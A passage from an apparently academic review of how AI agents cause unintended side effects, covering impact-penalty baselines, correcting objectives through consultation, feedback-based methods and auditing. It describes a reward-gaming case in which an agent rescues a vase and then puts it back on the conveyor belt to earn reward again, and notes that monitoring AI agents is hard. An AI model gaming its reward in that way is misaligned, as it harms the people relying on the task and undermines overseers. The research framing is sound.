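The choice of baseline causes difficulties, however. If an agent leaves a house and doesn't close the door, the wind may knock over a vase inside. If the baseline is doing nothing from the previous moment onwards, then once the door is open, the vase breaks in the baseline too, and the agent has no reason to go back and close the door. Krakovna and colleagues therefore compare the result with doing nothing from the start. But Lindner and colleagues discuss an agent whose task is to take a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls. With this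 baseline, the rescued vase counts as a change, so the agent may collect its reward and then put the vase back on the belt. Doing nothing can also be dangerous, as it is for an agent driving a car on a highway.

Lindner and colleagues argue that existing measures of distance still need some notion of value to distinguish harmful changes from harmless or useful ones. A measure based on goals the agent can still reach may give almost no weight to a splashed pedestrian, who will soon be dry, and a lot of weight to a scratch on a wall that nobody minds. *Be Considerate* points out that the measure Krakovna and colleagues use also depends on the agent's own abilities. It can therefore miss a loss to someone with different abilities. A general penalty can catch some harms that no list includes, but the designer needs to know something about people to make it catch the right ones.

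Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider an ideal case in which the robot leaves every unmentioned attribute unchanged. Any gain on its objective is then a real gain for the human. But the robot has to know what to leave alone, which they consider hard because the set of attributes is probably large and unknown.

### Consultation and audit

A designer can also correct the objective as harms come to light. In another version of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, the human regularly checks the state of the world and gives the robot a new objective. Each time, the human picks the attributes for which a given amount of resources adds the most utility. Utility then keeps rising until the same resources would add just as much if spent on the next attribute. If the human can make the robot leave all other attributes alone, a different way of choosing attributes at each step leads to the best possible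 state.

These results assume that the robot takes from unmentioned attributes only when this helps its objective, changes the world slowly compared with how fast the human reacts, and does not interfere with the corrections. Most importantly, they assume that the human sees the whole state, including everything the objective omits. Marklund and colleagues also suggest that an agent should keep learning what people want while it works, but they leave open when this would prevent a catastrophe.

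Saisubramanian and colleagues describe an agent that learns about side effects from feedback. It first finds the highest reward it can get on its task, then reduces side effects as far as it can without giving up more than a fixed amount of that reward. If the best route scores 12 and the designer allows a loss of 1, the agent can choose any route that scores at least 11. They warn that this method doesn't suit side effects that endanger life, because it puts the task first. They add that feedback takes effort to collect and can arrive late or be biased.

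Late feedback matters most for injuries. Suppose a company's robots make 2,000 trips a day and injure someone once every 10,000 trips, or once every five days, and that no signal records these injuries. If one victim in ten reports the injury, the company gets a report every 50 days on average, after ten people have been hurt. Consultation before deployment could prevent such injuries, but only if the designer invites the right people and they can imagine what the robot will do. People not yet born can't take part.

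Kolt doubts that the usual ways of monitoring a human agent will work well for AI agents, because their decisions are hard to interpret and they act very fast and on a large scale. An auditor who examines only the returns of the listed people has only the information that the objective uses, and so can't distinguish two policies that the objective scores equally. To find the missing harms, the auditor needs records that someone else collected for another purpose, such as hospital admissions, insurance claims or the bus company's accident reports.
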